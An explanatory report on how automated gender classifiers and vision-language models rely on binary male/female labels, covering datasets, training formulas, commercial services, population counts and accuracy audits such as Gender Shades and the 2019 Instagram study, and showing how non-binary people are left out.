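# Binary gender labels in automated gender classification and the neglect of non-binary people

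## What a gender classifier does, and what "gender" can mean in it

A gender classifier is a program that assigns a gender label to a person based on their face, voice, name, writing or behaviour. Researchers also call the technique automatic gender recognition. Nearly all such programs choose between two labels. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, describe existing face and voice systems as exclusively binary, with female and male as the only outputs.

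For example, an invented person named Robin is non-binary, which means that their gender is not exclusively man or woman. Their social media profile lists the pronouns they/she. They have long hair, and the hospital recorded them as female at birth. Robin uploads a photo to an online face-analysis service, which returns "female, 0.99".

The 0.99 is a confidence score, which most tools with two possible answers return alongside the prediction, as ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, pointed out. Luxand's *Gender, Age and Expression Recognition*, the manual for one commercial product, explains how to get one confidence score for "Male" and another for "Female". There is no score for anything else, so Robin's 0.99 measures only how strongly the program favours "female" over "male". Whether "female" is wrong depends on which fact about Robin the developers wanted the program to report.

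### Four things the label could refer to

One possible meaning of "gender" is sex assigned at birth, which a doctor or midwife records for a newborn, usually from visible anatomy. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) distinguishes this record from biological sex, which includes chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and secondary sexual characteristics. The two usually match, but intersex people have bodies that do not fit the typical male or female pattern, and birth registrars still record most of them as male or female. Some learn that they are intersex only at puberty or later.

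Gender identity is the gender a person understands themselves to have. Quaresmini and Zanotti hold that it determines a person's gender, so a person who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Gender identity can change over time, and a camera cannot capture it.

Gender expression covers the outward signs that people in a culture see as masculine or feminine, such as clothes, hair, make-up and voice. What counts as masculine or feminine varies from place to place. In many Western countries, a man in visible make-up will meet disapproval, and in some settings a woman with short hair and no make-up will too. Most people dress roughly as others expect, so expression is usually a decent clue to gender identity, though a poor one for people who dress differently.

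Perceived gender is the gender an observer attributes to someone. It depends partly on the observer, so two people can disagree about the same face. It matters here because many of the labels classifiers learn from are observers' judgements.

Robin's birth record lists them as female, but they identify as non-binary. Their hair leans feminine, and most strangers take them for a woman. The service's answer, "female, 0.99", is therefore correct about the record, a good guess at what strangers think, a crude summary of how Robin looks, and wrong about Robin's identity. If Robin cropped their hair, some strangers might start to see a man, but the record and Robin's identity would stay the same. If the hospital had recorded Robin as male, the same photo would still produce "female, 0.99". That answer would still match what strangers see, but it would be wrong about Robin's sex as well as their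 identity.

A developer could train a classifier to predict any of the four, given the right labels, but Quaresmini and Zanotti report that companies typically publish nothing to clarify whether their tools classify gender identity or sex. Realeyes' *Demographic Estimation API*, the current documentation for a commercial service, describes the output as "Detected gender (Male or Female)". UniFace's *Attributes* documents an open-source library that offers the same prediction under two names. A programmer can request a face's "gender" and receive a 0 or a 1, or request its "sex" and receive "Female" or "Male".

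Amazon is more forthcoming about its Rekognition service. AWS, its cloud-computing arm, states that the service's male/female prediction is based on physical appearance in a particular image, and that customers should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female. AWS's guidance rules out gender identity as the meaning of the label but leaves the other three meanings open. The actor's "female" label would be wrong if the target is sex, but correct if the target is perceived gender and the costume is convincing.

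Canada's 2021 census form also used the biological terms "male" and "female" as answers to a question about gender. Respondents and data users repeatedly complained about this, according to Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025). For 2026 the agency changed the answers to "man" and "woman" (or "boy" and "girl") and kept a separate question on sex at birth.

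Misgendering someone means attributing to them a gender that is not theirs, and both people and machines can do it. Quaresmini and Zanotti list several groups that face classifiers are liable to misgender. Trans men and women may have facial features that correlate with the sex on their birth record. People with unconventional hair or make-up are at risk whether or not they are trans. Non-binary people have no label available. Quaresmini and Zanotti also include people who reject classification by gender altogether, whom adding more labels would not help.

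### Who is non-binary, and how many people that is

"Non-binary" is an umbrella term that includes people with more than one gender, people whose gender shifts and people who have none. Of the people who wrote in their gender on Canada's 2021 census, 70.5% used the word "non-binary", according to Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022). Others wrote "fluid" (7.3%), "agender" (5.1%), "queer" (4.1%) or "Two-Spirit" (2.2%), a term specific to some Indigenous peoples of North America.

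Non-binary people are transgender by the usual definition, but many do not use the word for themselves. A transgender person is, broadly, someone whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Scotland's statisticians count non-binary people as transgender, while Canada's treat the two as separate groups. The Gender Census (2025), a volunteer-run online survey of people who do not fit wholly into "man" or "woman", drew 43,096 usable responses. Respondents could tick as many words as they liked: 61.7% ticked "nonbinary", 46.5% "trans" and 41.1% "transgender". They selected themselves, mostly through social media, so the percentages describe an online community better than a population. Williams Institute's *Nonbinary LGBTQ Adults in the United States* (2021) used data from 2016 to 2018, from a sample designed to represent the population, and found that most non-binary LGBTQ adults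 did not identify as transgender.

This directly affects the counts. The table gives figures from *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (Herman and Flores, 2025), the Canadian census release, and the Scottish Government's *Non-binary people in Scotland* (July 2025).

| Place and date of data | Question | Non-binary people | Age pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021–2023 | "Do you consider yourself to be transgender?" Those who say yes choose male-to-female, female-to-male or gender nonconforming | 707,100 adults, roughly 0.3% | Among all transgender people: 2.7% of those aged 18 to 24, 0.3% of those 65 and over |
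| Canada, 2021 | Separate questions on sex at birth and on gender, with room to write in a gender | 41,355 aged 15 and over, 0.14% | Average age 30.4, against 48.0 for the population; 0.34% of those aged 15 to 34 |
| Scotland, 2022 | "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" Those who say yes describe their status in writing | 9,033 aged 16 and over, roughly 0.2% | 52.6% aged 16 to 24; 2.4% aged 65 and over |

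The American and Scottish questions count people as non-binary only if they also say they are trans. Someone like Robin, who does not think of themselves as trans, answers no and is left out of the non-binary total. Both figures are therefore best read as counts of people who are non-binary and call themselves trans. (Herman and Flores also have to use "gender nonconforming", which often describes expression, as a stand-in for non-binary identity. Interviewers who had to explain the phrase defined it as not identifying only as a man or only as a woman.) The Canadian form does not require people to say they are trans, yet it produced the lowest share of the three, so wording cannot fully explain the differences. Countries differ, and people vary in how willing they are to tell a government about their gender.

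The wording of a census question still greatly affects the count. The 2021 census in England and Wales asked "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" and found 30,000 non-binary people, according to PinkNews' *Size of Scotland’s LGBTQ+ population revealed for first time* (2024). That is about three times the Scottish number in a population about eleven times as large. Another 118,000 people answered no and gave no further detail, and critics disputed the data. Scotland’s Census' *Quality Assurance report* lists differences between the forms that may matter. The Scottish form defined "trans", offered examples with "non-binary" first among them, and put the question straight after the one on sex. The English and Welsh form had no definition or examples.

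American estimates for transgender and non-binary adults together vary even more widely. Herman and Flores estimate 0.8%. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S*, based on telephone interviews in 2025, implies about 1.1%. Its question lists "transgender" among sexual orientations, and Gallup calls the non-binary share small without giving a figure. The highest estimate, 2.34%, comes from the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's analysis of 2.45 million responses to a Census Bureau survey from 2021 to 2024, reported in Reed's *Nearly 1/3 Of Young Adults Identify As LGBTQ+ According To New Report* (2026). Better American figures may be slow to arrive because, according to the Williams Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026), federal agencies have dropped more than 360 questions on sexual orientation and gender identity since January 2025, when an executive order ended federal recognition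 of transgender, non-binary and intersex people.

All three counts in the table skew young. Statistics Canada suggests that younger generations may be more comfortable reporting their gender, while the Scottish Government says that census data alone cannot explain the pattern. The pattern may not last. According to WORLD's *Fewer young people identifying as transgender, report says*, professor Eric Kaufmann combined several large surveys of American students and reported that transgender identification among college students fell from about 7% in 2023 to about 4%.

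Although these shares are small, a service that processed photos of a million American adults would give a male or female label to nearly 3,000 non-binary people, by Herman and Flores's cautious estimate.

### From photograph to label

Quaresmini and Zanotti divide the work of a face classifier into four steps. In the first, detection, the program searches Robin's photo for a face and crops the image around it. In the second, normalisation, the program resizes and aligns the crop so that faces can be compared, evens out contrast and brightness, and removes the neck and background.

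In the third step, feature extraction, the program turns the cleaned-up image into a list of numbers. A common method locates landmarks, which are key points on the face, and measures their relative positions. Other methods describe the texture of the skin and the pattern of light and dark across the whole face. In the fourth step, classification, a mathematical function that the developers have fitted to a large collection of labelled faces converts the numbers into a score for each label, and the program returns the label with the higher score. Neural networks largely merge these two steps, because they learn from the examples which features to extract. The calculation never uses Robin's profile, which lists the pronouns they/she.

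Knowing which features drive the result would help clarify what the label means. The program is in effect classifying gender expression if Robin's hair produced the "female" label, and something closer to sex if the shape of the jaw did. Quaresmini and Zanotti find the research unclear on this. In some studies, saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most influence an output, pick out parts of the face and exclude the hairstyle. Other work finds that hair plays a crucial part, even in systems that supposedly analyse only the face. Inspecting the software will therefore not necessarily reveal what a vendor's documentation leaves out.

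Classifiers for other inputs work in broadly the same way. A name classifier looks up a first name in records of how many men and women have had it and returns whichever is more common. A voice classifier measures acoustic properties such as pitch and resonance. A text classifier uses differences in word choice, style and subject matter between the male and female writers in its training examples.

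### What people use the label for

Advertising is the most familiar use of gender classifiers. Scientific American's *Can Gender Be Computed?* describes an advertising screen at a Norwegian pizzeria that guessed the sex of whoever stood in front of it and showed salad to women and meat to men. Diners found out when the screen crashed and displayed its code. Gender classifiers are also used for audience measurement, where a shop or website wants to know what share of its visitors are women, not the gender of any particular visitor. AWS recommends its own predictions for this kind of aggregate statistic.

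Access control is more demanding, because the label determines whether a particular person gets in. NIST, the American standards institute, considered this use in a 2015 evaluation of gender classification software. Such programs compute a score running from maleness to femaleness, and the operator chooses the cut-off. In NIST's test, a cut-off strict enough that the subject was female 99% of the time also turned away 10% of women.

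Social scientists use classifiers to study inequality. They may have a million scientific papers and no record of the authors' gender, so they infer it from first names and compare how often men and women publish or are cited. Quaresmini and Zanotti also mention healthcare, where software may use gender to estimate the risk of a disease.

These users need different facts. Disease risk often depends on sex, though the sex recorded at birth may be misleading for a patient who takes hormones or has had surgery. A researcher who suspects that editors undervalue women's work needs to know what gender the editors perceived, and a guess from the author's name may be more useful for this than the author's own account. Someone counting non-binary scientists needs to know how each scientist identifies, which can't be determined from a name or face.

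Some people reject this division of the subject and hold that only sex is relevant. In their view, human beings are male or female, the body determines which, and an inner sense of gender does not change it. After researchers found that commercial face software did badly on transgender and non-binary people, The College Fix, an American student news site, reported in its headline that the software "recognizes sex, not gender identity". On that view, the service labelled Robin correctly, and "misgendering" is the wrong word for what it did. Its mistakes would be cases like the actor in the wig, or a short-haired woman whom it labelled male. People who think identity determines gender would count Robin's label as a mistake, and also the label "female" for a trans man, which is correct on the sex-based view. Two evaluators could therefore run the same program on the same photographs and publish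 different error rates, because they define an error differently.

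## How the two-value label is built into data, training and software

Developers train a gender classifier on a database of photographs, each labelled with a gender. They treat these labels as the ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which they train the program and later test it. The database therefore determines the classifier's label set, which is the list of answers it can give. If every photograph is labelled "male" or "female", the classifier can return only those two answers.

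### Where the labels come from

For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 92 image databases that researchers use for facial analysis. They found the databases by noting every one mentioned in 277 research papers from 2014 to 2019.

Of the 92 databases, 34 contained no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only totals for the whole collection, such as the number of women who had posed. The other 33 labelled every image, all of them by gender but only 15 by race. The gender labels nearly always came in pairs, usually "male" and "female". One database put an "M" or a "W" in its file names, and a collection of family photographs used words such as "son" and "daughter". PubFig, a database of celebrities and politicians, had one label for "male" and another for "attractive woman". The only exception was RAF-DB,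 which listed 5% of the people in it as "unsure". That label recorded the annotators' trouble in choosing between two answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone in the photographs was non-binary.

Only four of the 33 databases included an explanation of how the gender labels were decided, and only two of those four cited a source for the categories. In most cases, a developer using the labels cannot tell whether the people in the photographs stated their gender or someone guessed it.

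The accounts that do exist mostly describe people looking at pictures. For PubFig, each face was judged by three workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. This rule removes careless answers, but it also removes faces on which careful people disagree, so the database looks more neatly divided than the original photographs did.

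The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a set of politicians' portraits for testing commercial classifiers on a balanced mix of skin tones. Its makers inferred each politician's gender from their name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. They said they used two labels because the systems and benchmarks they were evaluating did. This is reasonable for a test of existing products, but it is circular, because the products' two labels come from earlier databases that also had two.

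IBM's Diversity in Faces, the other database with a cited source, stored a machine estimate of gender anywhere between 0 and 1, alongside the judgements of human workers who chose between male and female. IBM's researchers wrote that their two categories correspond to biological sex, and that "gender" can also mean psychological gender or a social role. But the workers judged only from photographs, so their answers recorded perceived gender.

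Robin's photo would pass through any of these procedures without trouble, because three strangers would probably agree on "female".

Other researchers then reuse the same databases for years. *From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on facial and gender recognition published between 2010 and 2020. Fourteen used a database called Labeled Faces in the Wild, 13 used FERET, which dates from 1993, and 12 used Adience. Of the 48 papers that reported tests, 31 used more than one database. Nineteen teams collected their own photographs, but 11 of them also tested their programs on a shared set.

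Researchers reuse the same databases so that they can compare results. A new program counts as progress if it labels more of the same faces correctly than earlier programs did. If a program returned "non-binary" for a face in a two-label database, its score would fall, whoever the person was. Thieme and colleagues argue that reuse "calcifies" a view of gender that someone built into the data years or decades earlier. Reuse can also add gender labels to photographs that never had them. Scheuerman and colleagues note that outside researchers added such labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most popular database in the later review.

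### What training does with the label

To train a classifier, developers turn each label into a number, y. Suppose that y = 1 stands for "female" and y = 0 for "male" (the choice is arbitrary). The last stage of a typical classifier boils the features of a face down to a single score, z, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

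p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers read p as the probability that the right label is "female", and 1 − p as the probability that it is "male". During training, a second formula, the loss, measures how far p is from the label:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Because y is always 0 or 1, one of the formula's two terms is always zero. For a photo labelled "female", the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is 0.01 if p = 0.99, 0.69 if p = 0.5, and 4.6 if p = 0.01. Training adjusts the program in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the photos, so each photo pushes p towards either 0 or 1.

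Intermediate values of p still occur, because faces with similar features can have different labels. If a share q of a group of similar faces has the label "female", the average loss for that group is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. In a well-trained program, p is therefore an estimate of how often annotators labelled similar faces "female".

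A score of p = 0.5 means that the evidence is evenly split between the two labels. This may happen because the photo is blurred, the person is wearing a scarf, or they have features on which annotators disagree. None of these reasons indicates that the person's gender is something other than male or female. A man in a bad photograph may get 0.5, while a non-binary person may get 0.99.

Setting y = 0.5 for non-binary people would not solve this. The formula still works with that value, and the loss for their photographs would be lowest at p = 0.5. But the program would then give a non-binary person the same output as the man in the bad photograph, so nobody could tell them apart from the output.

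A classifier with more than two labels avoids that confusion. It computes a separate score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For label k out of K labels:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a softmax classifier has three labels: woman, man and non-binary. If one face gets scores of 2, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which indicates doubt between "woman" and "man". If another gets 0, 0 and 2, they are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, a fairly confident "non-binary". If the developer deletes the third label and keeps the first two scores, both faces get 0.5 and 0.5, so the output no longer distinguishes them. With two labels, softmax is the same calculation as the sigmoid, with z equal to the difference between the two scores, so the number of labels matters here, not the choice of formula.

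Adding a third output does nothing, however, unless some training photos carry the third label. For each label k, the loss changes with the score at a rate of p_k − y_k, where p_k is the probability the program gives the label and y_k is 1 if the photo has that label and 0 if it doesn't. If no photo has a label, its y_k is always 0, so every training step pushes its score down until the program practically never returns it. A few researchers have built datasets with a non-binary class, but whether a face contains anything from which a program could learn that class is a separate question.

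### The gender field in commercial products

Developers of apps and websites rarely train their own classifier. They send a photo to a commercial service, which returns data in a fixed set of fields. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examines ten such services through their documentation and their results on stock photographs.

| Service | Values in the gender field | Confidence score |
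|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Betaface, IBM | Male, female | Yes |
| Kairos | M, F | Yes |
| Clarifai | Masculine, feminine | Yes |
| Baseapp, Face++, Microsoft | Male, female | No |
| Google, Imagga | No gender field | – |

Wherever a gender field existed, it had two possible values. Clarifai differed by calling its field "gender appearance", which is closer to perceived gender than to sex, but this field also had only two values. None of the services the team later tested for accuracy could classify a non-binary person correctly.

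The confidence scores that accompanied a label never fell below 0.5, because a service with two labels returns the one with the higher probability, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Kairos showed both probabilities, and one of its results listed 0.00001 for female, 0.99999 for male and "M" for the type.

Clarifai also reported a score for each gender. For a photo of a young woman standing next to a statue, it gave 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that stored only the higher-scoring label would record her as feminine, with no sign that the scores were nearly equal. Baseapp, Face++ and Microsoft supplied no scores, so their customers could not spot such cases.

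The same companies also sold image labelling, which lists whatever the software detects in a picture. Each label has its own yes-or-no calculation, so several can score high at once, or none. For the photo with the statue, Clarifai returned "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904. The companies therefore already had software that could give a face two gendered labels or none. But the gendered labels were still words like "woman", "boy" and "aunt", and they could contradict the same company's gender field. Amazon labelled one image "female" at 0.612, while its gender classifier returned "female" at 0.992.

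The survey describes the situation in 2019, and some vendors have since withdrawn gender prediction. Others, including Amazon and Realeyes, still sell it with two values.

Software can record people as male or female even when they have given a different answer. Facebook users could choose only "male" or "female" until February 2014, when the company added a "custom" setting with 56 new options. Rena Bivens, a researcher at Carleton University, studied how the site's code had handled gender over its first ten years. As Carleton University's *Bivens Publishes Article on Coding Gender on Facebook* explains, the new options changed only what users saw. In the database, the software converted custom genders back into male or female according to the pronoun the user had picked.

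In *Programming Violence Under a Progressive Surface* (The Society Pages, 2016), Bivens describes this as software programmed to misgender its users. Facebook's users had told the company their gender, so it did not have to infer it from their faces. Scheuerman and colleagues say the conversion served advertisers. The finding concerns Facebook's first decade and doesn't show how the company stores gender today, but it does show that offering more options on a form doesn't guarantee that the stored data will keep them.

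### What researchers assumed

Two literature reviews help explain why so few developers questioned the label set. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences. Keyes checked whether each paper treated gender as binary (only two categories exist), immutable (a person's category cannot change) and physiological (visible features of the body determine it).

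| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender recognition | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Used gender recognition to test a more general method | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The first column is the most reliable because it takes little interpretation. Keyes counted a paper as binary if its authors said that gender has two categories, or if they described data with only male and female labels and did not mention that anything might be missing. Keyes counted 55 of the 58 papers as binary and reported that the other three did not describe their idea of gender at all.

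The figure for immutability depends more on interpretation. In one of Keyes's examples, researchers wrote that they suspected a face labelled "female" was "a man in a wig", which Keyes takes to mean that they did not consider that the person might be transgender. In another, researchers listed gender with age and race as "biological traits". Keyes worked alone, and another reader might have scored some of these remarks differently. The physiological figure is low for the more general papers mainly because their authors had little reason to discuss which parts of a face the program used.

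Keyes also examined 12 papers by researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, who had used gender classifiers as a tool. Most of the papers studied social media, and none mentioned transgender people or any limitation in how the classifier modelled gender. One team checked the software against Twitter profiles. Among 2,433 users who described themselves with words like "girl" or "mother", the classifier returned "female" for 82%. Among 2,033 who used words like "boy" or "father", it returned "male" for 86%. The check covered only people who used one of those words, so it would have left out someone whose profile simply listed the pronouns they/she.

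The review by Thieme and colleagues extends to 2020. Of the 50 papers reviewed, 43 did not mention transgender or non-binary people. Seven did, but that share may well be higher than in the field as a whole, because the search terms included "transgender" and "non-binary".

Six of the seven papers dealt only with people who move from one of the two categories to the other. They mostly defined being transgender by medical treatment, above all hormones. Several examined whether face recognition software could still match a person's photographs from before and after treatment, and one team raised the possibility that people might take hormones to fool such software. Another team used gender classification to judge the results of facial feminisation surgery. The software labelled 58.6% of the images from before surgery as female and 93.7% of those from after it, which the team called an "objective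 improvement". That study used the two-value label as a standard for patients to meet, although the label is based on how faces looked to annotators.

Only one of the 50 papers considered non-binary people. Its authors gathered pictures of non-binary celebrities and trained a classifier with an additional class.

### Do newer models still use two labels?

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, don't need a gender field. Many of them reply in ordinary sentences, so they can call someone "a woman", "a person" or "a non-binary person", which in principle removes the constraint described above. But researchers who measure gender bias in these models still routinely sort people into two groups, and they build the two labels into their questions and scoring.

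In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work for each of 15 occupations, and had a person remove any with visible signs of gender. They then asked four models to describe what the person in each picture was doing. Three gave neutral descriptions in essentially every case, such as "the person is arranging flowers". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male.

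The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. All four models stopped being neutral and answered "male" for every firefighter, construction worker, delivery driver and chef. They also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The researchers meant the question as a probe and do not claim that people normally use the models this way. But a company that needs to fill in a two-value gender field would have to ask a very similar question. Marin-Llobet and colleagues list their two-sided vocabulary of gendered words as a limitation. They say their method could accommodate non-binary categories, but they haven't tested this.

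Scoring rules can reduce a model's output to two labels even when the model is free to write anything. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, evaluated six models on four datasets, with every person labelled male or female. In one test, a model is given a picture of, for example, a doctor and must continue the phrase "The doctor and". The researchers compare the probabilities that the next word is "his" or "her", and count the more probable one as the model's answer. A model that assigned 90% to "their", 6% to "his" and 4% to "her" would be scored as having answered "male".

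Their rule for image captions is more forgiving, because a caption without gendered words counts as correct. "A person reading" would be acceptable for Robin, but the dataset would still list Robin as male or female. In a footnote, Xiang and colleagues say that they follow earlier work in using two categories and acknowledge that this does not cover everyone. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) likewise splits its 220 face photographs by "perceived binary gender".

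In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, to label people in pictures of everyday situations made by five image generators. The labels were "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell". When the team repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as a further option, the model assigned it to 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. They kept two genders for their analysis, partly because of this result and partly because, in their view, image generators do not produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender.

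The people in the pictures do not exist and have no gender identity, so none of the 5.7 million labels can be right or wrong about identity. The low count may reflect the images the generators produce or the labelling model's tendency to avoid the word, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It does show that adding an option to the question may change almost nothing if the model rarely picks it.

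Models like these have also begun to replace human annotators. In a second project, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. Three vision-language models sorted three million cropped images into "female", "male", "mixed" (for crops that show people of different genders) and "unclear". The team selected 100,000 of these crops, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, then trained a new classifier on them and ran it on 199.9 million crops. The procedure favours clear-cut cases, as PubFig's did with three paid workers in place of the three models.

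"Unclear" means that the crop shows no person or no visible cues, not that the person belongs to a third gender. The team compared the classifier's labels with human judgements on 648 images and found none labelled "male" by one and "female" by the other. The classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the human annotators had answered "unclear". The comparison shows that the software labels people much as observers do, which fits the team's aim of recording perceived gender only. They give two reasons for leaving out non-binary people: visual cues reflect appearance and not identity, and current models rarely recognise non-binary expression. They recommend that future image collections let people identify themselves, and they release the gender labels only on request.

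The two labels can also come from outside computing. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measures how often a text-only language model's stories about people in 15 occupations feature women, and compares the results with official American employment figures for 2025. Those figures divide workers into women and men, so the researchers did the same. They acknowledge that their method cannot measure how the model portrays non-binary people or uses neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as xe or ze), and they call for benchmarks that do not depend on two-category statistics.

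## Measuring accuracy when the right answer is not on the list

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test photos it labels correctly. To see how well it works for a particular group, they compute recall, the share of that group's members who get the correct label. If "correct" means matching a person's gender identity, a classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" has, by definition, a recall of zero for non-binary people. Sharper photos, more training data or a better network might change which label a non-binary person gets, but neither label would be correct.

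The zero depends on the choice of target. Scored against sex assigned at birth, a two-label program could do well on non-binary people.

### How a small group disappears from an average

In a hypothetical test of gender identity classification, 200 of the 10,000 people are non-binary and the other 9,800 are men or women. A two-label classifier that is right about 98% of the men and 98% of the women labels 9,604 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 96.04%. No two-label classifier can exceed 98% on this test, because it has no correct label for the 200 non-binary people.

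More generally, if a share s of the people are non-binary and the classifier is right about a share a of everyone else, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × a

With s = 0.003, which is roughly Herman and Flores's estimate for American adults, the same classifier scores 97.7%. A developer who expected 98% would hardly notice the difference, although the program is wrong about every non-binary person in the test. (Whether their rarity excuses the error is a separate argument.)

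One alternative is to compute recall for each group and take the mean. In this example, the mean is (98 + 98 + 0) / 3, or 65.3%, whether the test includes 200 non-binary people or 30. Even a classifier that was perfect on men and women would reach only 66.7%. Because this average gives small and large groups the same weight, it is a poor measure of how often the program errs overall, but it makes a complete failure on one group easy to see.

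An evaluator can also leave the 200 non-binary people out of the test, which raises the reported accuracy to 98% without any change to the software. Two-label databases can produce much the same figure even with every photo included. If annotators have labelled Robin, who is non-binary, "female", the program's answer counts as correct when it matches that label.

### What Gender Shades could and could not show

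The best-known demonstration that averages hide failures used only two gender labels. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photos of 1,270 politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each politician's final skin type label, and Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates for four groups.

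| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper derives these rates from what it calls positive predictive value, the share of a given label's uses that are correct. But the numbers fit its own totals only if they are recall, so 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's software labelled male.)

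A customer told only that IBM's classifier was 88% accurate would not have known that it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs explained the gap. The South African portraits were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types, yet all the people Microsoft's classifier misclassified in them were darker-skinned women.

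The benchmark could not show how the services treated non-binary people, because its labels recorded perceived gender and any non-binary politician would be in the data as a woman or a man. It also did not record who was transgender, so it could not show whether the services did worse on transgender people. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge this and call the services' two-label view of gender "reductionist".

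The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A company can reduce its errors on darker-skinned women by training on more photographs of them, because "female" is already a possible answer. Adding photographs of non-binary people would not correct the errors on them if each photograph still had to be labeled "male" or "female".

### The 2019 audit of commercial services

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman and colleagues used Instagram hashtags to test the services against people's own descriptions of their gender. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances to suggest words that people use for their gender. From about two dozen suggestions, they chose seven hashtags that were common on Instagram and fairly unambiguous: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They rejected "queer" and "transgender", among others, because these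 can have several meanings.

The researchers collected public posts from Instagram's feed of recent photos, since its feed of top photos favours celebrities and influencers. Each photo had to show exactly one face, with at least three-quarters of it visible and no blur or heavy filters. The final set had 350 photos for each hashtag, or 2,450 in all. The researchers avoided services that might keep the photos for their own use, and deleted the photos after the analysis.

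Four of the services tested had a gender classifier. The researchers counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

| Recall | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | – |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | – |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | – |
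| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | – |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% by definition |

The published table lists only 100 photos for Microsoft's perfect score on #woman, and the paper does not explain why. With 350 photos, a figure near 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points even if the sample is random, so small differences between services mean little. The 27-point gap between #man and #transman is far too large to be due to chance.

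Scheuerman and colleagues assigned a score of 0%, without measuring it, to the three hashtags for which no available answer could be right. Their table has dashes where the counts would be. CU Boulder's announcement of the research, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, reported that the services mischaracterised these users "100% of the time", which sounds like an experimental result. Quaresmini and Zanotti reprint the accuracy table without the three hashtags, though they mention in their text that the services cannot classify non-binary people. Including the three hashtags lowers mean recall from 88.4% to 50.5%.

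The table has only dashes for these 1,050 photos, so it doesn't show how many the services labeled "male" and how many "female", or with what confidence. Those measurements would have helped show whether the software treats non-binary people as borderline cases or labels them as readily as anyone else.

The services' labels matched the gender identity of most trans people in the sample, which counts against The College Fix's headline claim that such software "recognizes sex, not gender identity". If sex assigned at birth were the target, the services would have been right about roughly 29.5% of the #transman photos and 12.7% of the #transwoman photos. The software more likely responds to appearance, which hormones, hair and make-up can all change. Scheuerman, the lead researcher, is a man with long hair, and CU Boulder reports that half of the services labelled him female when he submitted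 his own picture.

### What the image labels and captions showed

Scheuerman and colleagues also read the descriptive labels that five services, this time including Google's, attached to 100 posts for each hashtag. The services labeled some photos "person" or "human", which would be acceptable for Robin, but often added gendered words. None used a label such as "trans man".

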